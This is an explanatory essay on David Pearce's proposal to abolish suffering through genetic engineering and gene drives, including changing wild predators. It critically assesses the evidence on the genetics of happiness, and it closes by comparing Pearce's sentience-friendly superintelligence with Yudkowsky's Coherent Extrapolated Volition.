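# David Pearce's Abolitionist Project and Sentience-Friendly Superintelligence

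## What does Pearce propose to put in place of suffering?

David Pearce, a British philosopher born in 1959, argues that humanity should use biotechnology to end all involuntary suffering, in humans and in every other animal that can feel. He calls this programme the abolitionist project. Its founding text is *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), a manifesto that he published online and has since extended with replies to objections. He uses "suffering" to cover everything from agony to boredom and mild disappointment, and he wants to end it mainly by changing the genes that make such states possible. In its place, he wants lives that still feel better at some hours than at others but never feel bad.

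Hedonic tone is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience feels, and hedonic zero is the neutral point between pleasant and unpleasant. Pearce wants to abolish all experience below hedonic zero and make pleasant experiences far better than the best ones people have now.

Pearce argues that natural selection preserved suffering because animals that found injury and hunger horrible did more to avoid them and left more offspring. Sadness and anxiety, he writes, are "frequently good for our genes; they're just psychologically bad for us". Happiness fades because feedback mechanisms in the brain return mood to its usual level after good or bad news (the hedonic treadmill). Pearce concludes that no amount of wealth or social reform will end suffering while the biology behind it stays the same. He thinks people can and should use genetic engineering to change that biology, first in humans and eventually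 in wild animals.

He has never expected this to be quick. In 1995 he allowed about a thousand years for it. In Pearce and Joy's *The Hedonistic Imperative: 30 Years On* (2025), an anniversary interview, he feared that suffering would last at least several more centuries.

### Two arguments for one programme

In the manifesto's second chapter, on his website HedWeb, Pearce gives two reasons for his proposal, and a reader can reject either one and still accept the other.

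One reason is that people spend much of their time trying to feel better, or less bad, and Pearce thinks they do it ineptly. They pursue love, money, status and good works, which all please them through the same reward circuits in the brain, and the pleasure wears off. If they want a good state of mind, changing the biology of mood is the efficient way to get it. This argument draws on psychological hedonism, the theory that people act on the prospect of pleasure or relief. Pearce treats the theory as a rule of thumb and not a law. He also does not take it to mean that everyone is selfish, since a person may find the thought of a friend's happiness, or even of dying for a cause, more satisfying than the alternative.

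The evidence for this is thin, and Pearce calls his own chain of argument "at face value, extremely weak". He relies partly on introspection, saying he has never caught himself choosing an option when the thought of the rejected one satisfied him more. He also points to addiction, since heroin can overwhelm the principles of very upright people, which suggests that the same chemistry motivates addicts and abstainers. But even if people always choose the option they find more satisfying to think about, satisfaction might not be their goal. A mother looking for a school where her son will be happy would not get what she wants from a pill that left her equally pleased while he was miserable.

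Polling gives some support to this doubt. In *The End of Suffering*, a 2006 article for the magazine *Philosophy Now*, Power reports a survey for a BBC series in which 72% of respondents said they would refuse a legal happiness drug that had no side effects. In the same survey, 81% wanted the government to put the greatest happiness ahead of the greatest wealth. Some of the 72% may simply distrust drugs, but the figure fits poorly with the idea that people want to feel good by any means.

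Pearce's other reason is moral and doesn't depend on what anyone wants. He is a negative utilitarian who holds that morality is about reducing suffering, and that no amount of happiness in some lives can justify the horrors in others. In his interview with Joy, he accepts the more exact label of lexical negative utilitarian, meaning someone who always prefers the outcome with less suffering and considers happiness only when the suffering is equal.

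It is not obvious why such a view should call for bliss at all. His answer is that boredom, regret and disappointment are suffering too, and that the surest way to exclude them is to build minds that are wonderfully happy by nature. He therefore expects negative utilitarians and classical utilitarians, who want to maximise happiness minus suffering, to support much the same programme in practice. (The same premise seems to favour destroying the world if nothing else would end suffering, an implication he acknowledged in 1995.)

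Pearce's moral case rests on a claim about what value is. He argues on HedWeb that value is a quality of certain experiences, as redness is, and so a real feature of the brains that have them. Nobody sensibly asks whether an experience that feels painful is really painful, and he thinks the same is true of an experience that feels valuable. This is his reply to sceptics who say that "suffering is bad" expresses an attitude and describes nothing.

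That still doesn't explain why one creature's agony gives another creature a duty to stop it. Pearce tries to explain this in HedWeb's *The Abolitionist Project* (2007), the text of talks he gave at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and elsewhere. He argues that no person or moment is privileged in physics, so if agony is wrong for one person, it is wrong for anyone, anywhere. This seems to be the weakest step in the moral argument, because a physics without a privileged observer is equally compatible with nobody's agony mattering.

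Perhaps for this reason, Pearce would rather people did not dwell on his negative utilitarianism. He told Joy that talking about it distracts from the project and may even harm it, and that many secular and religious outlooks can endorse the goal. In his 2007 talk on HedWeb, he describes the project as "Bentham plus biotechnology" for classical utilitarians and notes that Buddhists already treat suffering as the central concern. He argues that believers in an infinitely merciful God can hardly suppose that God wants less for living things than humans do. He adds that people who value many things besides happiness still set all of them aside when they or someone they love is in agony.

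The appeal is wide, but not as wide as that list implies. Replying to an objection in the manifesto, Pearce wrote that abolition conflicts with the ethics of all the major religions, with Buddhism as an "ambiguous exception". Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher when Power interviewed him, agreed that the core idea needs no utilitarian premise, because by anybody's standards the world contains a huge amount of unnecessary and undeserved suffering. That is a good reason to remove such suffering, but not necessarily all suffering. An anonymous academic draws a similar distinction in *Objections to bioethical abolitionism from a non-hedonistic perspective*, a critique that Pearce hosts on his site, HedWeb. The critic proposes an "abolitionism light" that would end unbearable suffering and despair but leave milder pains alone. Most ethical views could probably accept that, but ending even the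 mildest disappointment requires something closer to Pearce's own premises.

### Why not simply switch on the pleasure?

The crudest way to abolish suffering is wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's reward system. Rats with electrodes in the right place will press a lever to stimulate themselves for days, ahead of food, sleep and sex, with no sign of growing used to it. Pearce considers wireheading a legitimate choice for an individual but a bad plan for a species, although many people assume he wants something similar for humans.

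Pearce's main objection to wireheading, in the 2007 talk on HedWeb, is that it destroys sensitivity to information. If every state feels equally superb, a creature can't tell from its feelings whether it has eaten, hurt itself or made a mistake. Wireheads also have no wish to raise children, so other kinds of people would soon outnumber them.

Pearce proposes replacing suffering with "gradients of bliss", a motivational system in which some states still feel better than others but all are above hedonic zero. He argues that feelings guide behaviour through their differences rather than their absolute level. Some lifelong depressives are almost always below zero, yet they still prefer some days to others. Most people are sometimes above zero and sometimes below it. Pearce sees no reason why a mind could not always stay above it, and he points to "hyperthymic" people, who are exceedingly happy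 all the time by ordinary standards, though their happiness still varies, and who are typically energetic and productive. Someone who prefers Mozart to Beethoven could keep that preference and enjoy both far more.

An invented example shows what is right about this. Suppose a person's hours can feel like -8, +1 or +6, where zero is neutral, and a genetic change adds 20 to each. The hours now feel like 12, 21 and 26. All are above zero, but their order and the gaps of 9 and 5 between them are unchanged. The new values therefore carry the same information as the old ones about which hours are better and by how much.

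Now let the options differ in length, and suppose that the person goes by total pleasure.

| Option (invented figures) | Total before | Total after adding 20 per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One hour at +6 | 6 | 26 |
| Three hours at +1 | 3 | 63 |
| One hour at +6, then two hours at 0 | 6 | 66 |

Before the change, one hour at +6 beats three hours at +1. Afterwards it loses badly, because the longer option gets the increase three times. Any increase of more than 1.5 per hour reverses the choice. The last row shows that the reversal depends on the options differing in length. If the person lives through the other two hours, even in a neutral state, both options last three hours and the original order holds, 66 to 63.

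So raising the scale preserves choices between options of equal length, which include most everyday decisions. It can overturn choices about how much experience to have or create, such as how long to live or how many new beings to bring into existence. A person who compares totals and would once have slept through the hour at -8 now has a reason to stay awake for it. Someone who compares averages would see no reversal. Pearce tells Joy that a higher set-point, the level around which a person's mood varies, doesn't oblige anyone to change their "preference architecture". He is right about the choice between Mozart and Beethoven, but his claim is less secure for choices about lifespan and population.

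In his reply to the question of why permanent maximum bliss would not be better still, Pearce treats the gradients as the more practical stopgap and leaves the very long run open. He grants that machines might one day take over every task that now needs a dip in mood, and that a rational superintelligence might then see no reason to tolerate the dips.

### Do people need pain to learn and to judge?

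Pain makes people pull their hands off hot stoves. Bostrom pointed out to Power that anyone who removed pain would need another system to do this, and that psychological pain would be much harder to replace.

Pearce argues that something else could do pain's job without feeling awful. Engineers already build robots that learn to avoid damage and presumably feel nothing. Evolution produced pain because it cannot pass through worse designs to reach better ones, but human designers can. He suggests that artificial implants might detect and respond to injury, or that surgeons and geneticists might reroute the nerves that signal injury so that they excite brain cells that merely produce less pleasure than their neighbours. In a more recent post on HedWeb, he cites AI as proof that there are more sophisticated signalling systems than pleasure and pain.

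The robots are good evidence for the implants but rather poor evidence for the gradients. They avoid harm without either suffering or dips in pleasure, so they are little help in judging whether a slightly less blissful sensation would get a child's hand off a stove in time. Happy people are a better test. Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* includes the suggestion that people with a high set-point may already live fairly close to gradients of bliss, except when they are in really severe pain. That exception limits the evidence, because severe pain is the case at issue.

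Another worry is that a person who is delighted with everything might never notice a bad argument. Pearce agrees that people lose their critical insight in euphoric mania, and says he doesn't want that. He expects secure, happy scholars to welcome criticism that today's academics take as an attack. He also thinks long misery crushes people more often than it improves their character, and he cites learned helplessness, in which an animal that has failed to escape something painful stops trying even when escape becomes possible.

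These replies are reasonable, though they rest more on plausibility than on experiment. Pearce also concedes that some kinds of judgement or self-examination might require unpleasant feelings, in which case, he writes, the project would appeal to fewer people than he hopes.

### Getting stuck in a good place

Objection 23 on HedWeb is that a contented species might stop improving, which Pearce says nobody should dismiss lightly. He replies that even a state well short of the best would be far preferable to the present one, and that getting stuck in paradise is "precisely what some of us are after". He also points out that societies can get stuck without altering their biology. Finally, he argues that raising dopamine function, as he proposes, strengthens motivation and widens the range of activities that a creature finds rewarding, so enhanced people should explore more. He accepts that this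 reduces the risk without eliminating it.

The dopamine reply works better for an individual in a rut than for a whole civilisation, because people can be busy and curious within a way of life that none of them thinks to leave. Pearce himself makes this point about the present when he writes that most humans don't realise how trapped they are. Elsewhere in the manifesto, he predicts that nobody who had experienced the new states would ever choose to give them up, and that there can be "no going back". If he is right, an early design mistake could be very hard to undo.

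Bruce Charlton, then editor of the journal *Medical Hypotheses*, raised a harsher version of this objection. He argued that a society that made its citizens perfectly happy would probably lose out to one that kept them driven and a little dissatisfied. Pearce replied that happy people are harder to dominate, and that low-ranking rats on Prozac stop deferring to the others. Charlton granted that happy people are often driven, but still thought that a society would compete better if it tuned its citizens for drive rather than happiness. Gradients of bliss avoid part of this objection because they need not maximise happiness at every moment. How much drive people would keep if their whole hedonic scale were raised is an empirical question that the rat evidence doesn't settle.

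Bostrom advised going slowly until people have the wisdom to do it right. Pearce answers that people may need to improve themselves before they are wise enough to judge, and that some will suffer because of the delay. Surgeons adopted anaesthesia within about a year of its first public demonstration in 1846, long before anyone understood its risks, because surgery without it was so terrible. The comparison is strongest for extreme suffering. For people who are already fairly content, Pearce recommends rigorous testing first.

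### Pearce's influence

Pearce helped build transhumanism, the movement for using technology to overcome human biological limits. According to EA Forum's *David Pearce*, he and Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity+, in 1998. Bostrom told Power that Pearce's contribution was to make changing the brain almost his only subject, while other utilitarians mentioned it in a footnote, if at all, and with apparent embarrassment.

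His links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good, are looser. The entry on him at the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, notes his writing on wild animal welfare and the intelligence explosion. Its further reading includes "Why I don't focus on the Hedonistic Imperative", an essay by Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering. Pearce is director of bioethics at Invincible Wellbeing. He also sits on the advisory boards of the Qualia Research Institute, which studies consciousness, and of two groups concerned with suffering, the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering and the Center on Long-Term Risk. These positions show that the groups wanted his advice or his name, but not that he changed what they do.

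## Could biotechnology end suffering in humans and wild animals?

Pearce's argument relies on both the hedonic treadmill, which is a process of adaptation, and the set-point, the level at which that process settles. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, note that the classical theories assume this level is mainly heritable.

Pearce relies on the hedonic treadmill to argue that wealth and social reform cannot end suffering. If people adapted only partly to better circumstances, they would stay happier. His argument that changing genes would work rests on the genetic set-point, and here the treadmill helps him, since a person with a higher set-point should return to it after a misfortune. Evidence against the treadmill would weaken his case against reform without refuting his claim about genes.

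### How fixed is a person's happiness?

The classic evidence on genes and well-being comes from Lykken and Tellegen's *Happiness Is a Stochastic Phenomenon* (1996). They gave a well-being questionnaire to several thousand middle-aged twins found through birth records. Identical twins share nearly all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so researchers can estimate the influence of genes from how much more alike the identical pairs are. Genetic differences were associated with 44% to 52% of the variation in well-being. Income, education, marital status, social class and religious commitment each accounted for no more than about 3%. After retesting smaller groups 4.5 and 10 years later, Lykken and Tellegen estimated that the heritability of the stable part of well-being approaches 80%.

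That last figure describes differences in lasting happiness between people in one population, not how much of any one person's happiness comes from genes. It also doesn't limit how much a change in conditions could affect everyone's happiness. Height is highly heritable too, yet average height rose a great deal in the twentieth century as people ate better. Likewise, the figure can't show that gene editing would lift everyone above hedonic zero, because it comes from a population in which practically everyone suffers sometimes.

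The treadmill has held up less well than the set-point. Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006), in *Beyond the hedonic treadmill*, kept the idea of adaptation but revised the theory in five ways. People return to a level that is usually positive rather than neutral; this level differs between people; pleasant feelings, unpleasant feelings and life satisfaction each have their own level; the level can change; and people differ in how far they adapt. In a German sample followed for 17 years, the well-being of 24% of respondents changed significantly between the first five years and the last five, and that of 9% changed by about two standard deviations or more. Germans who married got only a short boost. Widowed people recovered almost completely, but this took about eight years, while divorce and layoffs had long-lasting effects. People who became disabled adapted very little.

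So Pearce is wrong if he means that circumstances make no lasting difference. But he can say that good circumstances don't end suffering, since people in rich, free countries still grieve and get depressed.

The third revision is more awkward for Pearce because, if pleasant and unpleasant feelings can move separately, making people happier on average won't necessarily remove their worst hours. Diener and colleagues did find that unpleasant feelings were more stable over the long term than pleasant ones in an Australian panel. That could mean suffering is more trait-like than pleasure, though stability alone doesn't show that genes cause suffering. In *The structure of well-being*, Bjørndal, Nes and colleagues (2023) studied more than 21,500 people, including twins, and argued that a single factor underlies well-being, with both genetic and environmental influences. Pleasant and unpleasant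 feelings could still move separately, because feelings can share a cause and respond differently to an event such as divorce.

Geneticists have also begun to look for the genes themselves. *Consistent effects of the genetics of happiness across the lifespan and ancestries* (2023) uses what was then the largest genome-wide study of happiness, in which Baselmans and Bartels compared the DNA of about 222,000 people with their answers when asked how happy they were. From this the researchers built polygenic scores, which add up the tiny effects of many genetic variants, and applied them to children aged 9 to 11, young adults, and older people. Published scores for well-being explain only around 1% of the differences between people, far less than twin studies attribute to genes, which limits what parents could do with them.

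### What do people without pain show?

Some single genes have much larger effects on physical pain. SCN9A carries the instructions for Nav1.7, a sodium channel that pain-sensing nerve cells need to fire. In 2006 James Cox, Geoffrey Woods and colleagues reported in *Nature* on six people from three families in northern Pakistan whose copies of SCN9A did not work. They had never felt pain, though they felt touch, warmth and pressure normally. All six had bitten their lips or tongues badly as small children, and most had broken bones. The researchers had first heard of a boy who earned money in the street by putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals, and who died before his fourteenth birthday after jumping off a roof.

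Pearce does not want to give anyone this condition. In *Compassionate Biology* (2016, updated 2021), written for BLTC Research, a group he founded, he recommends milder versions of SCN9A that keep pain as a useful signal but make it much less awful. He says that people and animals with unusually low pain sensitivity can function well, though he concedes that well-controlled studies across species are lacking. He also notes that the channel SCN9A encodes works in the nose too, and that low-pain versions are associated with a weaker sense of smell. This may be tolerable for humans, but it is a more serious problem for mice, which rely on smell to find food and avoid cats.

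Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, is Pearce's favourite example of a naturally happy person. She needed almost no pain relief after hand surgery, and Abdella Habib, James Cox and colleagues described her case in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia* in 2019. She scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression. She often burned herself without noticing until she smelled it, and she reported memory lapses. The researchers found that she had a common variant that weakens FAAH, the gene for an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a cannabis-like substance made by the body. She also lacked a stretch of DNA in a neighbouring gene, which they named FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained unusually high levels of anandamide.

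In 2023 Hajar Mikaeili, Cox and colleagues explained in *Brain* how the missing DNA does this. FAAH-OUT makes an RNA molecule that helps to keep FAAH switched on, so losing part of it turns FAAH down. But they also found that 797 other genes were more active than usual in Cameron's skin cells and 348 were less active, including some involved in mood and healing.

Her case shows that a person can live into old age, work and raise a family with very little pain or anxiety. This supports Pearce by removing the objection that such a life is biologically impossible. But one case can't show how often the same mutations would have good results. Doctors noticed her because she had reached her sixties in good spirits, and they would never have heard of a carrier who died young of a burst appendix. More than a thousand genes are affected, so nobody can be sure that anandamide explains her temperament.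 Pearce himself told Joy that researchers should study people like her for the "non-obvious pitfalls" of being born happy.

Drug companies have tried to copy both effects, so far without much success. A Pfizer drug that blocked FAAH raised anandamide but relieved arthritis pain no better than a placebo. In 2016 another FAAH blocker, BIA 10-2474, killed a volunteer in a trial in France and injured others, probably because it also acted on other enzymes. Drugs that block Nav1.7 have mostly done poorly in trials. Suzetrigine, a new painkiller that American regulators approved in January 2025, blocks a related channel, Nav1.8. These failures show that knowing which gene causes an unusual trait is not enough to reproduce it with a drug. They don't refute Pearce's genetic plan, because a mutation, unlike a pill, acts throughout the body from conception.

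### Will parents choose happier children?

Pearce expects happy genes to spread through parents' choices rather than government mandates. He argues that as more couples select or edit embryos, they will consider how each gene variant is likely to affect their child's mood and behaviour, and few will choose a tendency to depression. Genes for low mood would then begin to die out. Each generation could raise the level of happiness further, and Pearce asks whether anyone offered the choice would "prefer to be a hedonic billionaire or a hedonic trillionaire".

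Embryo screening is the part of this project that already exists. By 2025 several American companies were selling polygenic scores for embryos, mainly for disease risks but sometimes for traits such as intelligence. For happiness, the expected gains are discouragingly small. When a couple picks the highest-scoring of several embryos, the expected gain in standard deviations is the square root of half the share of variation that the score explains, multiplied by the average lead of the best embryo (about 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten). The table assumes an average couple and an embryo that survives to birth.

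| Share of variation in happiness that the score explains | Best of 5 embryos: expected rank among 100 people | Best of 10 embryos: expected rank among 100 people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% (roughly today's scores) | 53rd | 54th |
| 10% (hypothetical) | 60th | 63rd |
| 40% (close to the twin estimates) | 70th | 75th |

(The 100th person is the happiest.) With today's scores, a couple would go through IVF to move their child from the middle of the population to very slightly above it. Couples who also want good health or high intelligence would gain even less, because the embryo with the highest happiness score will seldom score best on the other traits. Selection can only choose among the parents' own genes, so it could not give a child Jo Cameron's deletion unless one of them carried it.

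Editing has no such limit. In January 2025 Peter Visscher and colleagues published a model in *Nature* suggesting that editing a fairly small number of variants could substantially reduce a person's risk of several diseases, including major depression. This is probably the best scientific support for Pearce's prediction, but the model assumes that scientists know which variants cause each disease and can safely change many of them at once, and they can't yet do either reliably. Several of the genes that BLTC lists as targets for mood, such as the serotonin transporter gene, come from small, older-style studies. In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues tested 18 popular candidate genes for depression in very large samples and found that they were no more strongly associated with depression than genes picked at random.

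Politics is another obstacle. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos, and a court later sent him to prison. Pearce says the reproductive revolution has stalled since then. In May 2025 three scientific and industry bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. A few American startups still raised money that year to research such editing, saying they aimed to prevent disease.

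One objection to genetic editing is that the child cannot consent to it. Pearce replies that no child consents to any genome, and that every baby conceived in the usual way is a "unique and untested" genetic experiment. This answers the objection about consent well, but it is a weaker answer to concerns about risk. Parents who conceive naturally pass on genes that have already worked in two adults, whereas an editor may introduce a combination that nobody has lived with, and the child may pass a mistake on to descendants.

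### Reprogramming predators

Even if humans managed all this, most of the suffering on Earth might remain, because wild animals vastly outnumber people. *Nature without Suffering* (Bruers, Davis and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that predators account for 55% of deaths among land vertebrates. Pearce, one of the paper's six authors, had set out a plan for predators fifteen years earlier in BLTC's *Reprogramming Predators* (2009, updated 2015).

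Pearce thinks people should first stop harming animals themselves, and that most will do so only when cultured meat is as cheap and tasty as meat from slaughtered animals. The next requirement is fertility control, because without predators, grazing animals would multiply until they starved. Wildlife managers would use long-acting contraceptives to hold their numbers down. Pearce points out that managers have already used contraception on elephants in South Africa's Kruger National Park as an alternative to shooting them.

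The managers could then give the predators contraceptives too and let them die out. Pearce says this is not absurd and compares it with the welcome extinction of smallpox. Alternatively, the managers could change the predators' behaviour. Electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres, which scientists have used to steer rats, could reward a lion for leaving zebras alone. The managers could also alter the predators' genes. Pearce mentions Kamunyak, a Kenyan lioness who adopted at least six baby oryx between 2002 and 2004 and guarded them against other lions. A lion like her would starve without another source of food, so Pearce proposes supplying cultured meat.

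By 2024 he and his co-authors preferred a more thorough change. Bruers and colleagues propose turning predators into plant-eaters over many generations by altering the teeth, gut and appetite of offspring, not of living animals. Evolution has already made a similar change in the giant panda, which descends from meat-eaters. They prefer this to extinction partly because they think it would be easier to reverse, and partly because they expect voters to accept harmless bears more readily than no bears. They admit that it would be slower, and suggest that in the meantime predators might hunt robots stuffed with cultured meat.

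### How would the genes spread?

Because nobody could edit every wild animal individually, Pearce proposes using gene drives, which are pieces of DNA that more than half of an animal's offspring inherit. A gene on only one of a pair of chromosomes normally has a 50% chance of reaching each offspring. The Royal Society of Biology's *Accelerating Evolution* explains that a drive that uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR cuts the matching chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it. The animal then has two copies and passes one to almost all its young.

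If the copying always works, the drive spreads quickly. Suppose 1% of the gene copies in a freely mixing population carry the drive and it does its carriers no harm. The share of copies without it then squares in each generation, from 0.99 to 0.98 to 0.96, and falls below 1% after nine generations. An ordinary harmless gene would stay at about 1%. Elephants have roughly 25 years between generations, so nine generations take about 225 years, which agrees with the "two or three centuries" that Pearce gives in BLTC's essay. He expects the spread to take two or three years in insects and two or three decades in small, fast-breeding vertebrates.

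His cost estimates of about $10,000 per species and several hundred million dollars for the whole non-human biosphere are harder to believe. At that rate, $500 million would cover 50,000 species, about the number of vertebrate species, so he seems to have left out insects. He also wants pilot studies, computer modelling, long-term monitoring and a second gene drive held in reserve to undo the first, and $10,000 per species could not pay for all that.

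Mammals have also been difficult. In 2019 Hannah Grunwald, Kimberly Cooper and colleagues reported that a CRISPR element copied itself in female mice but not in males, and that at best a little over 70% of a female's offspring inherited it. At that rate, a gene would take about 40 generations to spread from 1% to 99% of a population, instead of nine. It would not spread at all if carriers had over about 18% fewer offspring as a result, and a mouse that is slow to notice injuries might well lose that many. The University of Edinburgh describes its own work on mice as a proof-of-concept study. Its scientists aim to shrink pest populations by reducing the number of females, as an alternative to shooting and poison, rather than to improve the wellbeing of mice.

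Pearce accepts that natural selection would eventually break a gene drive that harmed its carriers, and that managers would have to release new versions. He also warns that terrorists could use the technology, for instance to make mosquitoes poisonous. In MIT Media Lab's *Gene drive should be a nonprofit technology*, one of the scientists who introduced CRISPR gene drives lists preventing animal suffering among their possible uses, but argues that only nonprofits should develop them for the foreseeable future.

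The 2024 paper casts some doubt on the plan for low-pain animals. Bruers and colleagues consider making prey less sensitive to pain as an alternative to changing predators, but reject the idea because pain protects animals from injury. Their evidence is about people who feel no pain, so it doesn't rule out a milder reduction. Still, the rejection suggests that Pearce has become more cautious. Brian Tomasik had already objected, in Reducing Suffering's *Will gene drives reduce wild-animal suffering*, that reducing pain sensitivity in all animals would dramatically change ecosystems.

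### Would it be a disaster, or a wrong?

One ecological worry is that without predators, herbivores would strip the land and starve. Bruers and colleagues reply that adult elephants and giant pandas have few natural enemies and don't usually overrun their habitats. They also note that animals eat less than 20% of plant matter on land, and that contraception could limit any surplus of animals. They call the evidence hopeful but too preliminary for strong conclusions.

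Elephants and pandas are the easiest cases for wildlife contraception because they breed slowly. Mice and fish are harder because they produce far more young than can survive, and nobody has shown how to deliver contraceptives across an ocean. Much of the uneaten plant matter is wood, which few animals can digest. Pearce's answer to io9, a science and technology site, was that malaria mosquitoes also keep the human population in check. He is right that a useful ecological role doesn't justify the suffering, but people still have to find something else to fill that role.

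Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher of animal liberation, wrote in 1973 that humans should leave wildlife alone because their record suggested they would make things worse. He added that interfering would be right if people could be reasonably certain it would greatly reduce suffering. As the technology improves, utilitarians face an uncomfortable choice between accepting something like Pearce's managed wilderness and giving up the view that predation is an evil to be removed.

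Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka object on different grounds. In *Zoopolis* (2011) they argue that wild animals form something like sovereign nations, able to run their own lives, and that removing all danger would take away their freedom to use their abilities. They would let people rescue an animal that had fallen through ice, but not abolish predation. Pearce would answer that a zebra being suffocated is as helpless as a toddler, and that nobody would let a lion eat a toddler out of respect for the toddler's independence. Donaldson and Kymlicka's argument seems weak for most individual wild animals, since the majority of fish and frogs die soon after hatching, before they can exercise much competence. They admit that it applies less well to such species. It is stronger for an adult deer or wolf, which has experienced much else in life before it dies.

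Others say that a lion that doesn't kill is no longer a lion. Pearce replies in BLTC's essay that if a creature's nature causes terrible suffering, calling it natural doesn't settle whether changing it would be wrong. He notes that male lions who take over a pride kill their defeated rivals' cubs, which few people would defend as a valuable part of being a lion.

### Several more centuries

In 2009 Pearce thought that the change to universal well-being could take decades if governments agreed on it, though his more cautious guess for the oceans was centuries. In 2025 Joy asked him whether superintelligent AI might now bring it much closer. Pearce said that recent AI had astonished him, but he still expected suffering to last for centuries, mostly for social reasons. Unless every prospective parent accepts gene editing, the old genes will persist. Factory farming is still spreading, and cultured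 meat has been slow to reach the shops, although he expects it to replace animal farming later this century. After that, humanity would still have to agree to redesign nature, and the small, predator-free ecosystems that might persuade people exist only in theory.

These reasons make his long estimate more believable than his short ones, since faster research does not by itself make parents or governments consent. Pearce still thinks humans will most likely end their own suffering first, and that some obscure sea creature will have the last unpleasant experience on Earth. But he told Joy that gene drives could in principle reverse this order, because marine animals that breed quickly would stop suffering before humans, who breed slowly. The last to suffer might then be people on a reservation who had refused to let anyone change their genes.

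## What should a sentience-friendly superintelligence aim at?

If people build a machine far more capable than themselves before they have ended suffering, the machine's goals could matter more than any gene drive. Most proposals for safe AI try to make it friendly to humans, which Pearce thinks is too narrow. In *Humans and Intelligent Machines* (2020), he suggests that "human-friendly Superintelligence" may one day sound as bad as "Aryan-friendly Superintelligence". He argues that a factory-farmed pig is at least as sentient as a toddler who can't yet talk, so a machine that protected only the toddler would be acting on a prejudice. In the slides for a talk, *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?*, he describes human-friendly AI as a way to "lock in" that prejudice. He would prefer a superintelligence that weighs every creature's point of view impartially, including a bumblebee's.

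Sentience-friendly AI might change creatures rather than leave them as they are. In his slides, Pearce compares posthumans to parents, who turn babies into adults without being "baby-killers". When Joy asked in 2025 whether human-like minds have any place in the future, Pearce said no. He wants today's humans, like all other animals, to be "reprogrammed or retired".

### Asking what humanity would want

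The best-known rival goal is Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in a 2004 paper of the same name. Under CEV, an AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred wants box B in the sense that matters here.

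The AI would act only where these improved wishes agree. The strength and clarity of wishes would count as well as the number of people who hold them, so a strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled wish of 60%. Yudkowsky also suggested that the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, though he had second thoughts about including that rule from the start. If people's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should shut down safely rather than guess. CEV is only a first step, because some other system could replace it if that were humanity's extrapolated wish.

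Yudkowsky designed CEV to avoid giving an AI a short list of moral principles, because its programmers might choose the wrong ones. He mentions a story in which robots protect people from all pain and distress but disregard their liberty. An AI told only to abolish suffering would face the same objection.

Pearce questions who "we" are supposed to be in CEV, and whether anyone could define humanity's extrapolated will more precisely than Rousseau defined the General Will. He argues that even if everybody endorsed CEV, they would disagree about what it meant and need a "meta-CEV" to settle the matter. He also thinks most people's core beliefs are largely false or contradictory, and doesn't see how a programmer could reconcile them in one consistent goal.

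Yudkowsky's paper has a partial answer to this. Some disagreements come from factual mistakes, which better knowledge would remove, and the AI can leave the others alone. Arbital's later article, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives the example that nearly everyone would agree on not being turned into paperclips but might never agree on pizza toppings. An AI could prevent the paperclip outcome without interfering in the choice of toppings. This approach works well for emergencies but helps less with questions such as whether to redesign wild nature, where well-informed people might still want opposite things. Programmers would also still have to choose what "knew more" or "thought faster" means, as Yudkowsky admits.

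Pearce also objects that CEV might itself end in hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. If pleasure really drives people, a fully informed humanity might choose to become pure bliss, which Pearce says would defeat CEV's purpose. He compares this bliss to heroin, which one addict advised others not to try because it was "too good".

But CEV counts only the desires that people would want it to count, and many addicts would rather be rid of their craving. The objection therefore works only if psychological hedonism is true even of people's considered wishes, and Pearce's evidence for that theory is thin. Even if the theory were true, CEV would not obviously have failed. Yudkowsky expects some part of a good future to horrify people today, and hedonium might be that part.

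### Would humanity choose to protect animals?

A defender of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) can argue that it needs no special clause for animals. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to discover which normal practices people would later regard as crimes, as they now regard slavery, and he gave keeping chimpanzees in cages as a possible example. He would let humanity's extrapolated wishes decide whether to give chimpanzees a say in the next round.

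Arbital gives three reasons not to include other mammals in the extrapolation from the start. First, people might be wrong about how much mammals matter, but if leaving them out is a mistake, the extrapolation would correct it. Second, the extrapolated wishes of animals might be very strange. Third, people who want animals protected should have to use some of their own bargaining power to get it, because others may not share their view. Arbital suggests that a small group with strong feelings could succeed, since few people would gain much from hurting animals once they had a superintelligence.

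This is plausible for factory farming, which people could replace with little sacrifice. Predation is a harder case, because some people care strongly about keeping nature wild and would use their own bargaining power to defend it.

Yudkowsky also concedes that a selfish majority could vote to let people create sentient beings and torture them. As a safeguard, he proposes that a person he calls the Last Judge might inspect the result and be able to switch the AI off, but the victims would still depend on human sympathy.

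Arbital's reasons for excluding animals also seem inconsistent with its reasons for including very young children and uncontacted tribes. Neither group can support or oppose an AI project, but the article includes them partly because they will live in the future the AI creates and because ignoring powerless living people seems unkind. Both reasons also apply to pigs. The better argument against giving a pig a vote is that nobody knows what it would want if it knew more and thought faster. Pearce can accept this argument because he only needs the AI to count the pig's suffering, not its opinions.

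Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an AI would protect animals only if it predicted that humans would decide to, while Pearce wants that protection guaranteed. A guarantee is safer for animals if Pearce is right about what matters, but an AI built to his specification would lock in his mistake if he is wrong.

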